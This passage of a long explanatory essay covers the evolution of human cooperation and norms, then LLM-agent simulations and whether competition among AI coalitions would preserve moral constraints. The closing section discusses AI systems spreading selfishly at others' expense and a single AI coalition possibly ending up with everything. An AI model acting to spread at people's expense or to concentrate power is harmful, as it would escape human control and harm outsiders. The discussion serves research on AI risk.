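where B is what each contributor adds to the product. Powers and Lehmann set B at 0.9, and h usually settled between 0.8 and 0.9. If h is 0.85 and contributing costs, say, 0.2, cheats do worse as long as contributors make up at least 60 per cent of the members.

When everyone lived on a single patch, cooperation always broke down eventually. A member's preference for h affected all members equally, so nothing favoured a good value. Random changes could push h close to 1, which left almost nothing for penalties, and cheats took over. People who stayed out then replaced the cheats, who still bore the burden of running an institution that produced nothing.

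When there were many patches, cooperation lasted, and groups grew from about 20 people to about 200. Patches with a productive institution sent out more migrants, who carried their preferences with them. The institutions' benefits covered what they took to run, but competition between groups, acting slowly through growth and migration, kept them beneficial.

The simulation doesn't show that real groups need outside competition to change their norms, because its people inherit their preferences from their parents and cannot change them when a rule works badly. Alanya's fishers spent a decade adjusting their maps and rotations in response to problems. Groups can improve their rules by learning from their own mistakes, whereas in the model improvement depends on migration.

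### Fairness and the choice of partners

Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued in 2013 that the sense of fairness comes from competition to be chosen as a partner, without competition between groups. Suppose two people collect honey worth 10 units and one proposes how to divide it. The other can leave and find a new partner, which takes time worth 1 unit, and has an even chance of being the proposer next time. Whatever the usual split, he can expect 5 on average from the next partnership, or 4 after subtracting the lost time, so he should refuse any offer below 4. The easier it is to find someone else, the closer the division must come to equal shares. A person known for taking too much would find few partners, so natural selection would favour people who care about fairness for its own sake.

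In large societies people often know nothing about a stranger's past. Qirko (2021), in *The Role of Culture in Evolutionary Theories of Human Cooperation*, suggests that social roles partly make up for this, because people can roughly predict a stranger's behavior from their age group or occupation. That would extend partner choice beyond acquaintances, although a role is less informative than a record of how someone has behaved.

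Partner choice may explain why people accepted the rules described above, since the rotation at Alanya gave every boat the same chances and the cut in the Raymond Basin was proportional for everyone. But partner choice cannot explain why people kept to the rules. Pasadena could not move to a basin with more honest users, and a herder caught in a raid cannot look for better companions. Where people have to share a water source or fight together, cooperation depends on enforcement.

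### What the records say about the rival accounts

Bargaining can change norms much faster than group replacement can. The New Guinea estimate for replacement was 500 to 1,000 years, whereas Alanya took 10 to 15 years to repair its rules and the Raymond Basin took seven. Singh and colleagues describe Cheyenne chiefs who settled a quarrel over a borrowed horse by immediately announcing that nobody could borrow one without asking. Qirko also cites experiments in which even brief exposure to a norm changed how people played cooperation games. Fast change can still involve imitation, since the Central Basin settled in under four years partly by copying West Basin.

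The records support the design account's claim that groups can change their norms without rivals. Alanya's fishers did not have to outcompete another fishery, and the Raymond Basin's water users reached their agreement before anyone nearby had a similar one to copy. Courts and cooperatives may exist because states that had them did better than states that did not, as proponents of cultural group selection could argue, but that would not explain why Alanya succeeded and Bodrum failed under the same national laws.

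The accounts also differ on how long harmful norms last. If punishment can hold any rule in place, a bad rule should persist until a rival group displaces it or sets a better example. If people design their own rules, those that hurt nearly everyone should eventually disappear, while those that hurt only the weak may stay. The Kachin tribute fits the prediction about rules that hurt only the weak. The evidence on rules that hurt nearly everyone is mixed. Alanya and three California basins ended costly races, but Mawelle kept its surplus nets and Bodrum's fishery stayed crowded. Ostrom chose her cases because they were informative, so they cannot show how often groups succeed.

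The groups that succeeded were also much smaller than the Turkana, with about 30 to 750 parties, most of whom could meet or send a lawyer. The Turkana have no assembly that could vote on whether men should fight at the front. Elders in one section may have agreed that they should, but bargaining explains less well how that rule came to bind all the other sections.

### When designed rules compete

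Even if people design most rules, competition between groups may decide which rules become common. Singh and colleagues accept that cultural group selection "clearly occurs". They expect self-interested enforcement to sometimes produce the different rules that competition between groups then selects among, and sometimes to block this process. For example, a chief who gains from a rule may keep it even though it weakens his people against their neighbours. In *The emergence of locally adaptive institutions*, Glowacki emphasises how flexibly people build institutions to suit changing conditions, which could reduce the role of competition.

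The California basins show that a designed rule may spread with little selection. Raymond's formula went from 32 parties to more than a thousand because a lawyer explained it to the neighbours and the state's highest court had upheld it. This resembles Pinker's example of the king who copies a good law on its merits, although in the Price equation the spread could still count as a gain for the groups that had the rule. The case would be stronger evidence for cultural group selection if basins without the rule had run dry and lost their people to basins that had it, but Ostrom reports no such losses.

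## Which norms group competition favours, and whom they protect

Competition between groups can spread a rule, whether inherited or designed, only if the rule helps the groups that keep it. The calculations so far have included only the loss to the member who obeys, but some norms also weaken the whole group against its rivals. For example, a people that refuses to enslave captives or rob foreign merchants gives up gains that its enemies may take.

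### When a norm costs the group as well

The simple public good can be extended to cover this case. As before, each follower gives up c and creates a benefit b that the whole group shares. Each follower's restraint now also costs the group k in its competition with rivals, and this loss falls on all members, whether or not they keep the norm. A follower still does worse than a free rider in the same group by only c, because both of them bear k. But a group of followers now does better than a group of free riders by only b − c − k. The earlier condition, that the group effect divided by the individual cost must exceed (1 − F_ST) / F_ST, becomes (b − k)/c − 1 > 1/F_ST − 1, or

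F_ST × (b − k) > c

Suppose everyone in several ports could rob visiting merchants. Anyone who refuses gives up 1 unit of plunder, but merchants bring more goods to ports where they are safe, and each honest citizen adds 20 units to the port's shared trade. If F_ST is 0.1 and honesty does not weaken a port against its rivals, the left side is 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is more than 1, so honesty spreads. If rival ports spend their plunder on warships and take 12 units from a port for each of its honest citizens, the left side is 0.1 × (20 − 12) = 0.8, which is less than 1, so honesty declines.

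| F_ST | The norm spreads only if k is below |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 18 |
| 1 | 19 |

Reducing what each member gives up also helps. If the port compensated honest citizens so that each gave up only 0.1 units, the norm could survive a k of almost 19 even at an F_ST of 0.1. But once k reaches b, the left side is zero or negative whatever F_ST is, and greater differences between ports make the norm decline faster. Fines could then keep people honest for a while in a port that already had the norm, but every contest between ports would work against the norm.

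The size of k depends on how rival groups behave. A port loses little by sparing merchants if its neighbours spare them too, and it may even gain from honesty if merchants avoid ports that rob. Researchers have not measured b, c and k for real norms in this way, but they have studied whether people extend their norms to outsiders, which is where a loss to the group is most likely.

### Altruism and hostility together

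In the simplest case, a norm of helping everyone does badly in competition between groups because some of the help goes to rivals. A norm of helping members and fighting outsiders avoids this disadvantage. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) call hostility to other groups parochial altruism when it harms the individual but benefits the group. They use a simulation to explain how it could evolve even though altruism and hostility would each die out alone.

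The simulated population has 20 groups, each with 26 adults of one generation. Each person is either altruistic or not, and either hostile to outsiders (parochial) or tolerant. Altruists give up 0.01 units to produce 0.02 for the group to share. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 units from every tolerant person on the other side. A tolerant person therefore gains 0.026 units from peace with a wholly tolerant group, more than anyone receives from their own group when it is wholly altruistic.

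The chance that a meeting turns hostile is 1 minus the product of the shares of tolerant people in the two groups. If each group is 90 per cent tolerant, that chance is 19 per cent, and if each is half tolerant, it is 75 per cent. A hostile meeting leads to war more often when one side has many more parochial altruists, who are the only people willing to fight. War kills 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides. The war ends in a draw unless the stronger side wins, in which case it also kills many of the losers and settles their land.

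Over thousands of generations the population was usually either warlike or peaceful. In the warlike condition, about two thirds of people were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. In the peaceful condition, most people were tolerant and selfish, only 4 per cent were parochial altruists and about a quarter of meetings were hostile. Shifts between the two were rare but could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Tolerant altruists, who help their own group and live peacefully with others, were never common for long.

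War could sustain parochial altruism without being unusually deadly. In the warlike condition, war killed 3.6 per cent of the population each generation, less than a third of what Bowles had estimated from archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Larger groups and more migration made groups more alike, which made parochial altruists rarer.

Tolerant altruists are absent partly because of how the simulation was designed. Choi and Bowles fixed the size of every group except when one conquered another, so a peaceful and generous group could not grow or send out settlers. They did this to isolate the effect of war, and it makes conditions harder for altruism. But the simulation therefore cannot show whether peaceful generosity would spread if groups could grow by prospering. It also did not allow a hostile group to copy a neighbour that was richer because it traded.

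The simulation also models genes, and Choi and Bowles acknowledge that nobody has found the genes it assumes. They add that conclusions about present-day behaviour would need to take cultural learning into account, because teaching can redirect or override hostility to outsiders. The simulations by Efferson and colleagues described earlier also favoured parochial generosity.

### Whose losses people punish

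Choi and Bowles offer their model to explain an experiment that Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr published in 2006. The participants came from two neighbouring groups in Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Wolimbka. One player received 10 kina and decided how much to give to a second player, who had nothing. A third player had 5 kina and could spend 1 to take 3 from the first player, or 2 to take 6. Players knew which groups their partners belonged to, but not who they were.

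The punishers protected victims from their own group much more than victims from the other group, whichever group the stingy player belonged to. Stingy players expected leniency from punishers in their own group, and they gave less when the punisher was from that group. So punishers enforced the sharing norm mainly when the victim was from their own group, rather than as a general rule.

Bernhard and her colleagues regarded this as a puzzle for existing models of group selection, and called for models that include interactions between members of different groups. Choi and Bowles point out that punishing an outsider costs the outsider's group three times as much as the punisher's, so it could give the punisher's group an advantage in a contest between the two. The same pattern could arise without a history of such contests, since people who expect their own group to defend them have reason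 to defend its other members.

### War and cooperation

If competition between groups favours parochial norms, war should make people more cooperative with their own side but not with others. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reviews studies of people who lived through recent wars and reanalyses the data from 16 of those studies. People with more exposure to violence tended to join more local groups and behave more generously in experimental games, even many years later. The effects were similar for victims and perpetrators.

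In a large survey in Sierra Leone, where civil war lasted from 1991 to 2002, 44 per cent of households had lost a member. People from households that had suffered directly were 6.5 percentage points more likely than others to attend community meetings. In another study there, adults divided money between themselves and someone from either their own village or a distant one. Eight years after the violence, its victims were 23 percentage points less likely than other people to choose selfishly towards fellow villagers, but no less likely to do so towards people from the distant village. In Georgia, six months after the 2008 war with Russia, children more affected by the war were more generous to classmates but not to other children.

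Ethnic and religious divisions played little part in the war in Sierra Leone, and many communities formed their own defence forces. The outsiders in the study there were therefore not enemies, and victims became more generous towards their fellow villagers rather than towards one side in the conflict. In Tajikistan, by contrast, neighbours had often fought one another during the civil war of the 1990s, and people who had experienced violence trusted anonymous fellow villagers less, especially where opposing sides lived intermixed. Violence thus seems to strengthen cooperation among people who see themselves as on the same side, which may be a smaller group than the village.

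Bauer and colleagues call the bias towards insiders "somewhat speculative", because few studies distinguished insiders from outsiders and those that did defined them differently. They note that the studies compare individuals who suffered more with others who suffered less, and so cannot measure what war does to a society as a whole. People who were already active in their communities may also have been more likely to suffer violence, though the researchers tried to allow for this. The studies show individuals changing within a few years, which is faster than selection between groups, and none shows that cooperative groups outlasted others. Earlier selection might still have shaped how individuals respond to war.

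### The same virtues in sixty societies

People who hold parochial norms may not find them unusual. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographic accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, bravery, deference to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid.

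The result provides little evidence about fairness to strangers. The instructions for classifying the texts counted preferential treatment of one's own group as helping it, and described respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". A society that forbade theft among its members and admired theft from its neighbours would count as respecting property, as would the Turkana, who condemn raids on other Turkana and approve of raids on foreigners. Fairness in dividing disputed resources appeared in fewer societies than any other behaviour, and the coders at first disagreed widely about which passages described it.

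Such agreement also limits what competition between groups can explain. If every society admires bravery and loyalty, these values can't give one society an advantage over another unless societies differ in how strictly they enforce them or, like the Nuer and the Dinka, in how many people their rules cover.

Curry and colleagues predict that people will condemn cooperation only when it undermines cooperation on a larger scale, as when thieves work together to rob a bank. On that view, loyalty to a small group should give way when there is more to gain from cooperating with outsiders.

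### Markets, religions and fairness to strangers

Trade offers such gains, so it could make a norm that protects outsiders an advantage rather than a handicap. In 2010 Joseph Henrich and a large team reported in *Science* on fairness in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers, who bought almost none of their food, to wage earners in Missouri, who bought all of it. *Experimenting with Social Norms*, a book about the project, describes its three games: the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a game in which a third party could punish an unfair division. All used real money, partly because people may not mean what they say about imaginary choices.

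Populations that bought a larger share of their food made more equal offers. Followers of Islam or Christianity also tended to offer more, although not in every game, and people in larger communities punished unfair offers more. Henrich's team concluded that fairness towards strangers spread with the institutions that made large societies possible, and is not simply part of human nature.

Trade may make people fairer, but communities of fair dealers may also attract more trade. The team allowed for differences in wealth and education, but with only 15 populations, other differences, such as the reach of the state, could explain the result. Money may also mean different things in different places. The Hadza made low offers in the dictator game although they share meat with the whole camp, so a low offer need not mean that people lack norms of sharing. Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues (2010),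 in *The ‘spiteful’ origins of human cooperation*, also found that people in smaller societies gave less in the dictator game but were just as ready to reject unfair offers made to themselves. People there evidently object to unfair treatment, even if they give little to an anonymous recipient.

The recipients were usually unnamed members of the player's own community, so the games measure how players treat people they cannot identify more than how they treat foreigners. Even a firm link between markets and fairness would not show that groups with fair norms displaced others. As with the workers in competitive industries discussed earlier, people who trade with strangers every week may simply learn what strangers expect.

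World religions may protect more strangers than a tribe does without extending that protection to people of other faiths. In a 2016 study by Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues, 591 people in eight communities divided coins between distant strangers of their own religion and either themselves or local believers. Those who thought their god knew more about people's conduct and punished it more gave more to the distant strangers. The study did not test how participants would treat people of other faiths.

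### Norms that seem to harm the group itself

Parochial norms harm outsiders, but some customs appear to harm the people who keep them. In *Sick Societies* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued that many societies kept customs that damaged their members' health or threatened their own survival. He criticised other anthropologists for assuming that any long-lived custom must serve some purpose.

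One of the cases he discussed is the Marind-anim of southern New Guinea, who believed that women became fertile through intercourse with many men of the husband's clan. They organised this at weddings and on other ritual occasions. Twentieth-century medical workers found many of the women infertile, and one likely cause was infections that the ritual probably spread. The Marind-anim also raided distant peoples and raised captured children as their own. If the ritual did reduce births, the group's success in war may have hidden the damage and allowed the harmful custom to last. But venereal disease was spreading in the region by the early twentieth century, and it is hard to tell how much harm the ritual did before then.

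According to the theory, some harmful norms can survive competition between groups. Suppose a custom brings its followers prestige, so that they do 1 unit better than others in their group who ignore it, but a group in which everyone follows it does 4 units worse than a group in which nobody does. By the simple threshold, the custom declines only if F_ST is above 0.2. At 0.08, the average that Bell and colleagues found for neighbouring countries, it would keep spreading. If all the neighbouring groups had the custom, competition between them could not remove it. Even where groups differ enough, the New Guinea estimates suggest that replacement might take centuries.

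Some customs that look useless turn out to be protective. Joseph and Natalie Henrich studied Fijian taboos that forbid pregnant and breastfeeding women to eat certain fish, and found that these were the species most likely to carry a dangerous toxin. The women did not need to know this to benefit. Such cases are a reason to be cautious about calling a custom harmful, but they don't show that most customs are beneficial. Researchers who look for hidden benefits are also more likely to report finding one than finding none.

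The disagreement is partly about what harm means. Female genital cutting causes pain, infection and sometimes death. In 2017 Janet Howard and Mhairi Gibson compared women from 47 ethnic groups in West Africa and found that cut women had more surviving children than uncut women where cutting was common, and fewer where it was rare. This is probably because uncut women marry less well where most families expect cutting. Parents who have their daughters cut may therefore be responding sensibly to what other families do, even though all the daughters would be healthier if every family stopped. Counting surviving children does not measure the injury, and it cannot show whether the custom strengthens or weakens an ethnic group against its neighbours.

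## Simulated populations of AI agents

Researchers can rerun a population of AI agents many times and change one thing at a time, whereas they cannot rerun a human society's history with a different custom. In most of these experiments, each agent is a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of human text to generate similar text. The model reads the rules of a game and a record of earlier moves, then chooses a move.

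### What agents copy, and from whom

In these experiments, a text or a choice passes from one agent to the next, and selection leaves the model itself unchanged. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), an early study of this kind, had large language model (LLM) agents pass on written strategies. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who copy one another's choice of AI assistant. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) gave new agents an altered copy of a successful agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task.

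| Study | What agents or users copy | Whom they copy | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | A written strategy | The richer half of the population | One population of 12 |
| Willis and colleagues | A model and an attitude, selfish or collective | A random user, more often if better paid | Groups of 4 or 64, drawn afresh for each game |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | A system prompt | One of the five most profitable agents | One population of 20 |

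The populations of 12 and 20 are single groups, so a norm in them can change only through selection among members or through alterations in copying. Willis and colleagues simulate groups that differ, but each group dissolves after one game of 20 rounds. None of the three simulates the whole of cultural group selection, which requires groups that keep their own norms for generations and replace one another. The experiments are relevant to parts of the process, such as how copying works and how group size changes the payoff from cooperation.

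### Ten generations of giving

Vallinder and Hughes had groups of 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds the agents meet in pairs, and one agent in each pair chooses how much to give up. The other receives double that amount. The same two agents never meet again, so a donor cannot expect repayment. But the donor sees how much the recipient gave the last time it was a donor, so agents can withhold gifts from those who gave little. After the last round, the six agents with the most units survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game begins again.

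The researchers ran this five times for each of three models, then repeated it with a punishment option that let an agent spend some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's.

| Model | Five runs without punishment | Effect of allowing punishment | Encounters with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cooperation grew in three | Agents much richer | 0.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable growth, and several runs rose and then crashed | Agents much poorer | 14.29% |
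| GPT-4o | Slight decline in all five | Little change | 1.65% |

The same rule helped one population and badly harmed another, much as punishment did among students in different cities. In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave away 50 to 54 per cent of their resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation cannot develop unless initial generosity is above some threshold. The models of punishment described earlier have a similar threshold, but five runs are too few to establish one here.

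It is also uncertain how much of the growth came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had just read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, generosity will spread regardless of which agents survive. Nettle emphasises this kind of change during transmission.

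### Selection and bias in copying

Pilgrim and colleagues dealt with this problem by adding a population without selection. Their 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, did a hard arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds and earned 100 units for any answer. In one market, agents were fined 500 units for a wrong answer, so they had to be right at least four times in five to avoid losing money. In the other, agents paid 1 unit for each token they produced (a token is a word or a piece of one) and were not fined for mistakes. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a system prompt that was a rewritten copy of a profitable agent's. In the population without selection, agents neither earned nor paid anything. Two randomly chosen agents were replaced each round, and the new prompts came from randomly chosen parents.

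| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% and 94% | 312 and 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% and 10% | 309 and 160 |
| Neutral | 38% and 67% | 310 and 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 points without selection, about half as much as under the fines. With ten runs per condition, that rise could be chance, or the model may tend to make prompts more careful whenever it rewrites them. Only changes beyond this rise can be attributed to selection. In the market that charged for tokens, selection was strong enough to act in the opposite direction, and in eight of the ten runs the whole final population descended from one original agent.

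An agent that writes out its working uses more tokens and makes fewer mistakes. At the start, a typical agent in this market lost about 209 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth. The survivors were those whose prompts told them to answer at once, and they were usually wrong. No agent chose to become less accurate, since the agents never learned the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory. Careful work burdened the agent and benefited whoever needed the answer, and it disappeared because nothing rewarded it. The market was a single population of rivals that had no dealings with one another, so it had no group that could gain from being accurate.

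### Why groups of four cooperate and groups of 64 do not

Willis and colleagues asked what happens when hundreds of people let AI assistants act for them. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each write 512 strategies per game for each of two attitudes, collective and selfish. The prompt asked for strategies that were, for example, altruistic or prosocial for the collective attitude, and opportunistic or self-interested for the selfish one. Each model then turned its strategies into computer code.

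A population of 512 simulated users began with a mix of models and attitudes. In each generation a user's assistant played four games of 20 rounds. The user then looked at one other user, chosen at random, and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(own payoff − other's payoff))

where payoffs run from 0 to 1. Users with equal payoffs copy each other half the time, and a user who earned the minimum copies one who earned the maximum 73 per cent of the time. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0 per cent when players jointly earn the least possible and 100 per cent when they earn the most.

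| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game each player has 1 unit a round to keep or contribute. Contributions double, and the group of n players divides them equally, so a player earns

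2 × (number of contributors / n) + 1 if the player kept the unit

Each member earns 2 units if everyone in the group contributes and 1 unit if nobody does, whatever the group's size. But a contributor gets back only 2/n of the 1 unit contributed, which is 0.5 units in a group of 4 and 0.03 in a group of 64. Contributing is therefore a net loss to the contributor at both sizes. Altruism this strong cannot spread in groups drawn at random, so players who always contributed would become less common at either size.

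Cooperation survived in the small groups because the strategies respond to what others do. Suppose some assistants contribute in the first round and afterwards only if everybody else did so in the round before, while the rest never contribute. Four of these conditional contributors together earn 40 units each over 20 rounds. If one of the four never contributes, the others stop after the first round, and the free rider ends with 21.5 units and the others with 20.5. A conditional contributor therefore risks half a unit for the chance of earning 18.5 more, and does better on average than a free rider once conditional contributors make up about 30 per cent of the population. In groups of 64 they must make up about 95 per cent, because one free rider is enough to end cooperation. If they were half the population, three random partners would all be conditional contributors one time in eight, and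 63 partners almost never.

The collective strategies that Gemini wrote came closest to the strict rule in this example, while Claude's and GPT's would mostly keep contributing if one of three partners did.

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, because a few groups happen to consist entirely of collective users and far outperform the rest. They expected more games per generation to average out this luck, but raising the number from 4 to 16 changed the share of collective users by at most two percentage points. Cooperation in the small groups therefore seems to have been advantageous on average, without depending on a lucky draw.

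In the common resource game, players each harvest one or two shares per round from a stock that regrows. If everyone takes one, the stock recovers fully and each player ends with 20 shares after 20 rounds. A player who always took two while three partners always took one would run the stock down to less than half and end with about 23. With 63 such partners, the same player would barely reduce the stock and would end with about 39.

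The collective risk game is different because only half of a group's members need to contribute. If they do, everyone receives 2 units, and any further contributor gives up a unit without benefiting the group. In a group of four, members average 2 units if all of them contribute and 2.5 if only two do. Groups made up wholly of contributors are therefore not the most successful, and differences between groups do little to favor the collective attitude.

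The label a user chose also did not always match how the assistant behaved. In the common resource game with groups of 4, 84 per cent of users ended up with Gemini, about half of them with its selfish strategies, which harvest moderately enough to preserve a small group's stock. When Willis and colleagues made selection four times as strong, the share of users with collective strategies fell from 56 to 12 per cent, but welfare rose slightly. In the large groups, 65 per cent of users ended up with selfish GPT strategies in the public goods game and 80 per cent in the collective risk game.

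Larger groups did worse at every strength of selection that Willis and colleagues simulated. But the players were anonymous and could not talk, punish or build a reputation, so the simulation omits the means human groups use to sustain a norm among hundreds of people. Users also chose from a fixed set of strategies, so nobody could invent a better rule during the 2,000 generations.

### Voting on a rule for a shared lake

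In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), ten agents fished a lake whose stock regrew either slowly or quickly. They did not know the formula that linked effort to catch, so they had to learn the effects of their choices from experience. Each round they could pay to punish another agent, see how some of the others had fared, and propose and vote on a rule for everyone. A run ended when the fish ran out, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

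To find out what sustained the lake, the researchers removed the agents' ability to see others' results, the vote, or both, for three of the seven models.

| What agents could use | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Others' results only | 17.6 |
| The vote only | 27.1 |

Copying successful agents barely helped because the agent with the biggest catch was often the one overfishing. A shared rule helped most where agents had started out selfish, and there the lake lasted 38 rounds on average with the vote alone. This agrees with Ostrom's cases, in which users of a common resource repaired their rules without a rival group. But agents could punish in every version. Gupta and colleagues removed punishment only in simulations with simple programmed agents, where cooperation then collapsed.

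The choice of model affected survival more than the agents' initial attitudes did. In the fast-growing lake, the model accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival, and the initial mix of altruistic and selfish agents accounted for 2 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 agents often lasted all 50 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o agents usually lasted about 30. With voting alone, GPT-4o agents survived 17 rounds on average, compared with 32 for the other two models in that test. The simulation had only one lake and one community, so a better rule could not spread from another community.

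### Team rivalry without selection

Efferson and colleagues argued that repeated interactions and competition between groups sustain cooperation only in combination. Tonini and Galke (2025) looked for the same pattern in three small language models in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*. Six agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs under three conditions: everyone played everyone else without teams, two teams of three played only against each other, or two teams of three played everyone, teammates included.

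| Model | No teams | Opposing team only | Teams, playing everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The percentages are the share of moves that were cooperative. Two models cooperated most when both elements were present, as the theory predicts, even on the first move against an unidentified partner. Cogito did not follow this pattern, and it also did worst on questions about how the game worked.

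The result is weaker evidence for the theory than the match suggests. The prompt told agents without teams to seek the highest personal score, agents facing only the other team to seek the highest group score, and the rest to seek both. Most of the extra cooperation was between team-mates, and agents pursuing a group score had an obvious reason to cooperate with them, since mutual cooperation brings a team 6 points, one-sided cooperation 5 and mutual defection 2. As in the Paris experiment with competing pairs, rivalry changed the incentives. The agents facing only the other team also played it repeatedly, so that condition does not isolate the effect of competition. No team grew, shrank or copied the other, and the agents in the five-run tournament had no descendants to whom they could pass a norm.

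### Favouring the group one has watched

Competition between groups depends on members keeping to their own group's norm. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested how readily 18 language models do this, 15 from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, shared out points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider.

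When giving was free, the group's name alone made agents favour their own side, by a median of about 6 points across the 12 models where the effect was clear. When agents could keep the points instead, this effect fell to about 2 points, and most of the favouritism came from what had happened in the ten rounds. Chen then replaced those rounds with invented records. The table shows, for some of the models, the points an agent's own side received minus the points outsiders received.

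| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had shared equally | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

This is strong conformity, and it extended to strangers who carried the group's name. Like punishment in the earlier models, it can preserve a difference between groups whether or not the norm is useful. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, since it copied generosity to outsiders much more readily than favouritism. On several mid-sized and small models, wording the prompt more plainly removed most or all of the effect of the shared history.

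Critics have argued that such results may only reproduce the models' training data, which includes many accounts of people taking sides. Chen replies that an agent reproducing those accounts would not follow its own group in favouring the other one. That is a good answer if the complaint is only about taking sides, but the models may also have learned conformity from human writing, which is full of people who go along with those around them. Agreement between these agents and human players is therefore weak support for any theory of how the human behaviour evolved.

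Chen's agents could also change groups, which bears on the migration route. In one experiment three groups started with very unequal public wealth, and every agent received an offer to move for free and keep what it had. No agents accepted on eight of the 15 OpenAI models, and at most 10 per cent did on six others. Most of those who stayed said their own group had treated them well. When the richest other group invited them, most agents left on two of the older models, but almost none did on several of the stronger ones. When their own group had turned on them, more than nine in ten agents on 14 of the 15 models gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave. Unlike the human players in the 2006 migration experiment, agents like these would therefore seldom join a group just because it was richer.

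## Whether competition between AI coalitions would protect moral constraints

No experiment has yet made lasting groups of AI agents, each group with its own values, compete over many generations. Predictions about whether such competition would protect moral constraints must therefore rely on models of human groups and on history. A moral constraint is a value that forbids certain acts even when they would bring an advantage, such as a rule against ever cheating a partner. An AI coalition is a set of AI agents, with or without human members, that acts together and competes with other coalitions. A firm's agents and the staff who direct them could form a coalition, as could a state's automated forces.

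The hopeful argument starts from the human record. Groups whose members could trust one another traded and fought better than groups of cheats, and rules of fair dealing spread. If AI coalitions compete in the same way, those with trustworthy agents should do best and their scruples should become common. For that to happen, five things have to be true:

1. Many separate coalitions exist and go on competing.
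2. They differ in their values and pass them on.
3. A coalition that keeps a moral constraint does better for keeping it.
4. Rivals cannot get the same benefit without holding the value.
5. The constraint protects outsiders, humans included, as well as members.

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would favour selfish AI systems, by which he meant systems that spread at others' expense, intentionally or not. AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk that competition had produced human kindness and could produce something similar among AIs. Both reasoned largely from biology, without evidence from competing AI coalitions.

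### How many coalitions would last

Hendrycks expects a large and varied population of AI systems, because armies, firms and private users want different things from them and a group of specialists often beats a uniform one. Millidge makes a similar point with plankton, which compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean. No single species has taken over, because when one becomes common, others gain by specialising against it.

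Millidge also describes a pressure towards fewer, larger units. A pharaoh who wanted distant land had to send a general, who might try to become pharaoh himself, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself. If disloyal subordinates have been the main limit on the size of empires, AI coalitions could outgrow any state, and Millidge thinks it very possible that one would end up with everything.

The number of coalitions matters because chance plays a large part when few remain. Suppose half of them keep a constraint, and a coalition that keeps it beats one that doesn't in 60 per cent of contests. As in Bowles's model of warring groups, the winner splits into two coalitions, one of which replaces the loser. The constraint then eventually spreads to all N coalitions with probability 1 / (1 + (2/3)^(N/2)), by a standard result for random walks.

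| Number of coalitions | Chance that the constraint spreads to all |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

If only one coalition in 20 has the constraint at the start, the chance that it spreads is about 33 per cent, so competition would usually eliminate a useful new constraint.

If winning coalitions absorb the losers instead of splitting, 20 coalitions become one after 19 contests, and selection between coalitions stops. The survivor's moral constraints would then decay if the mechanism-neutral version of the theory is right, or last as long as its members enforced them if the normative version is right. Enforcement could also preserve a cruel rule, with no rival left to displace it.

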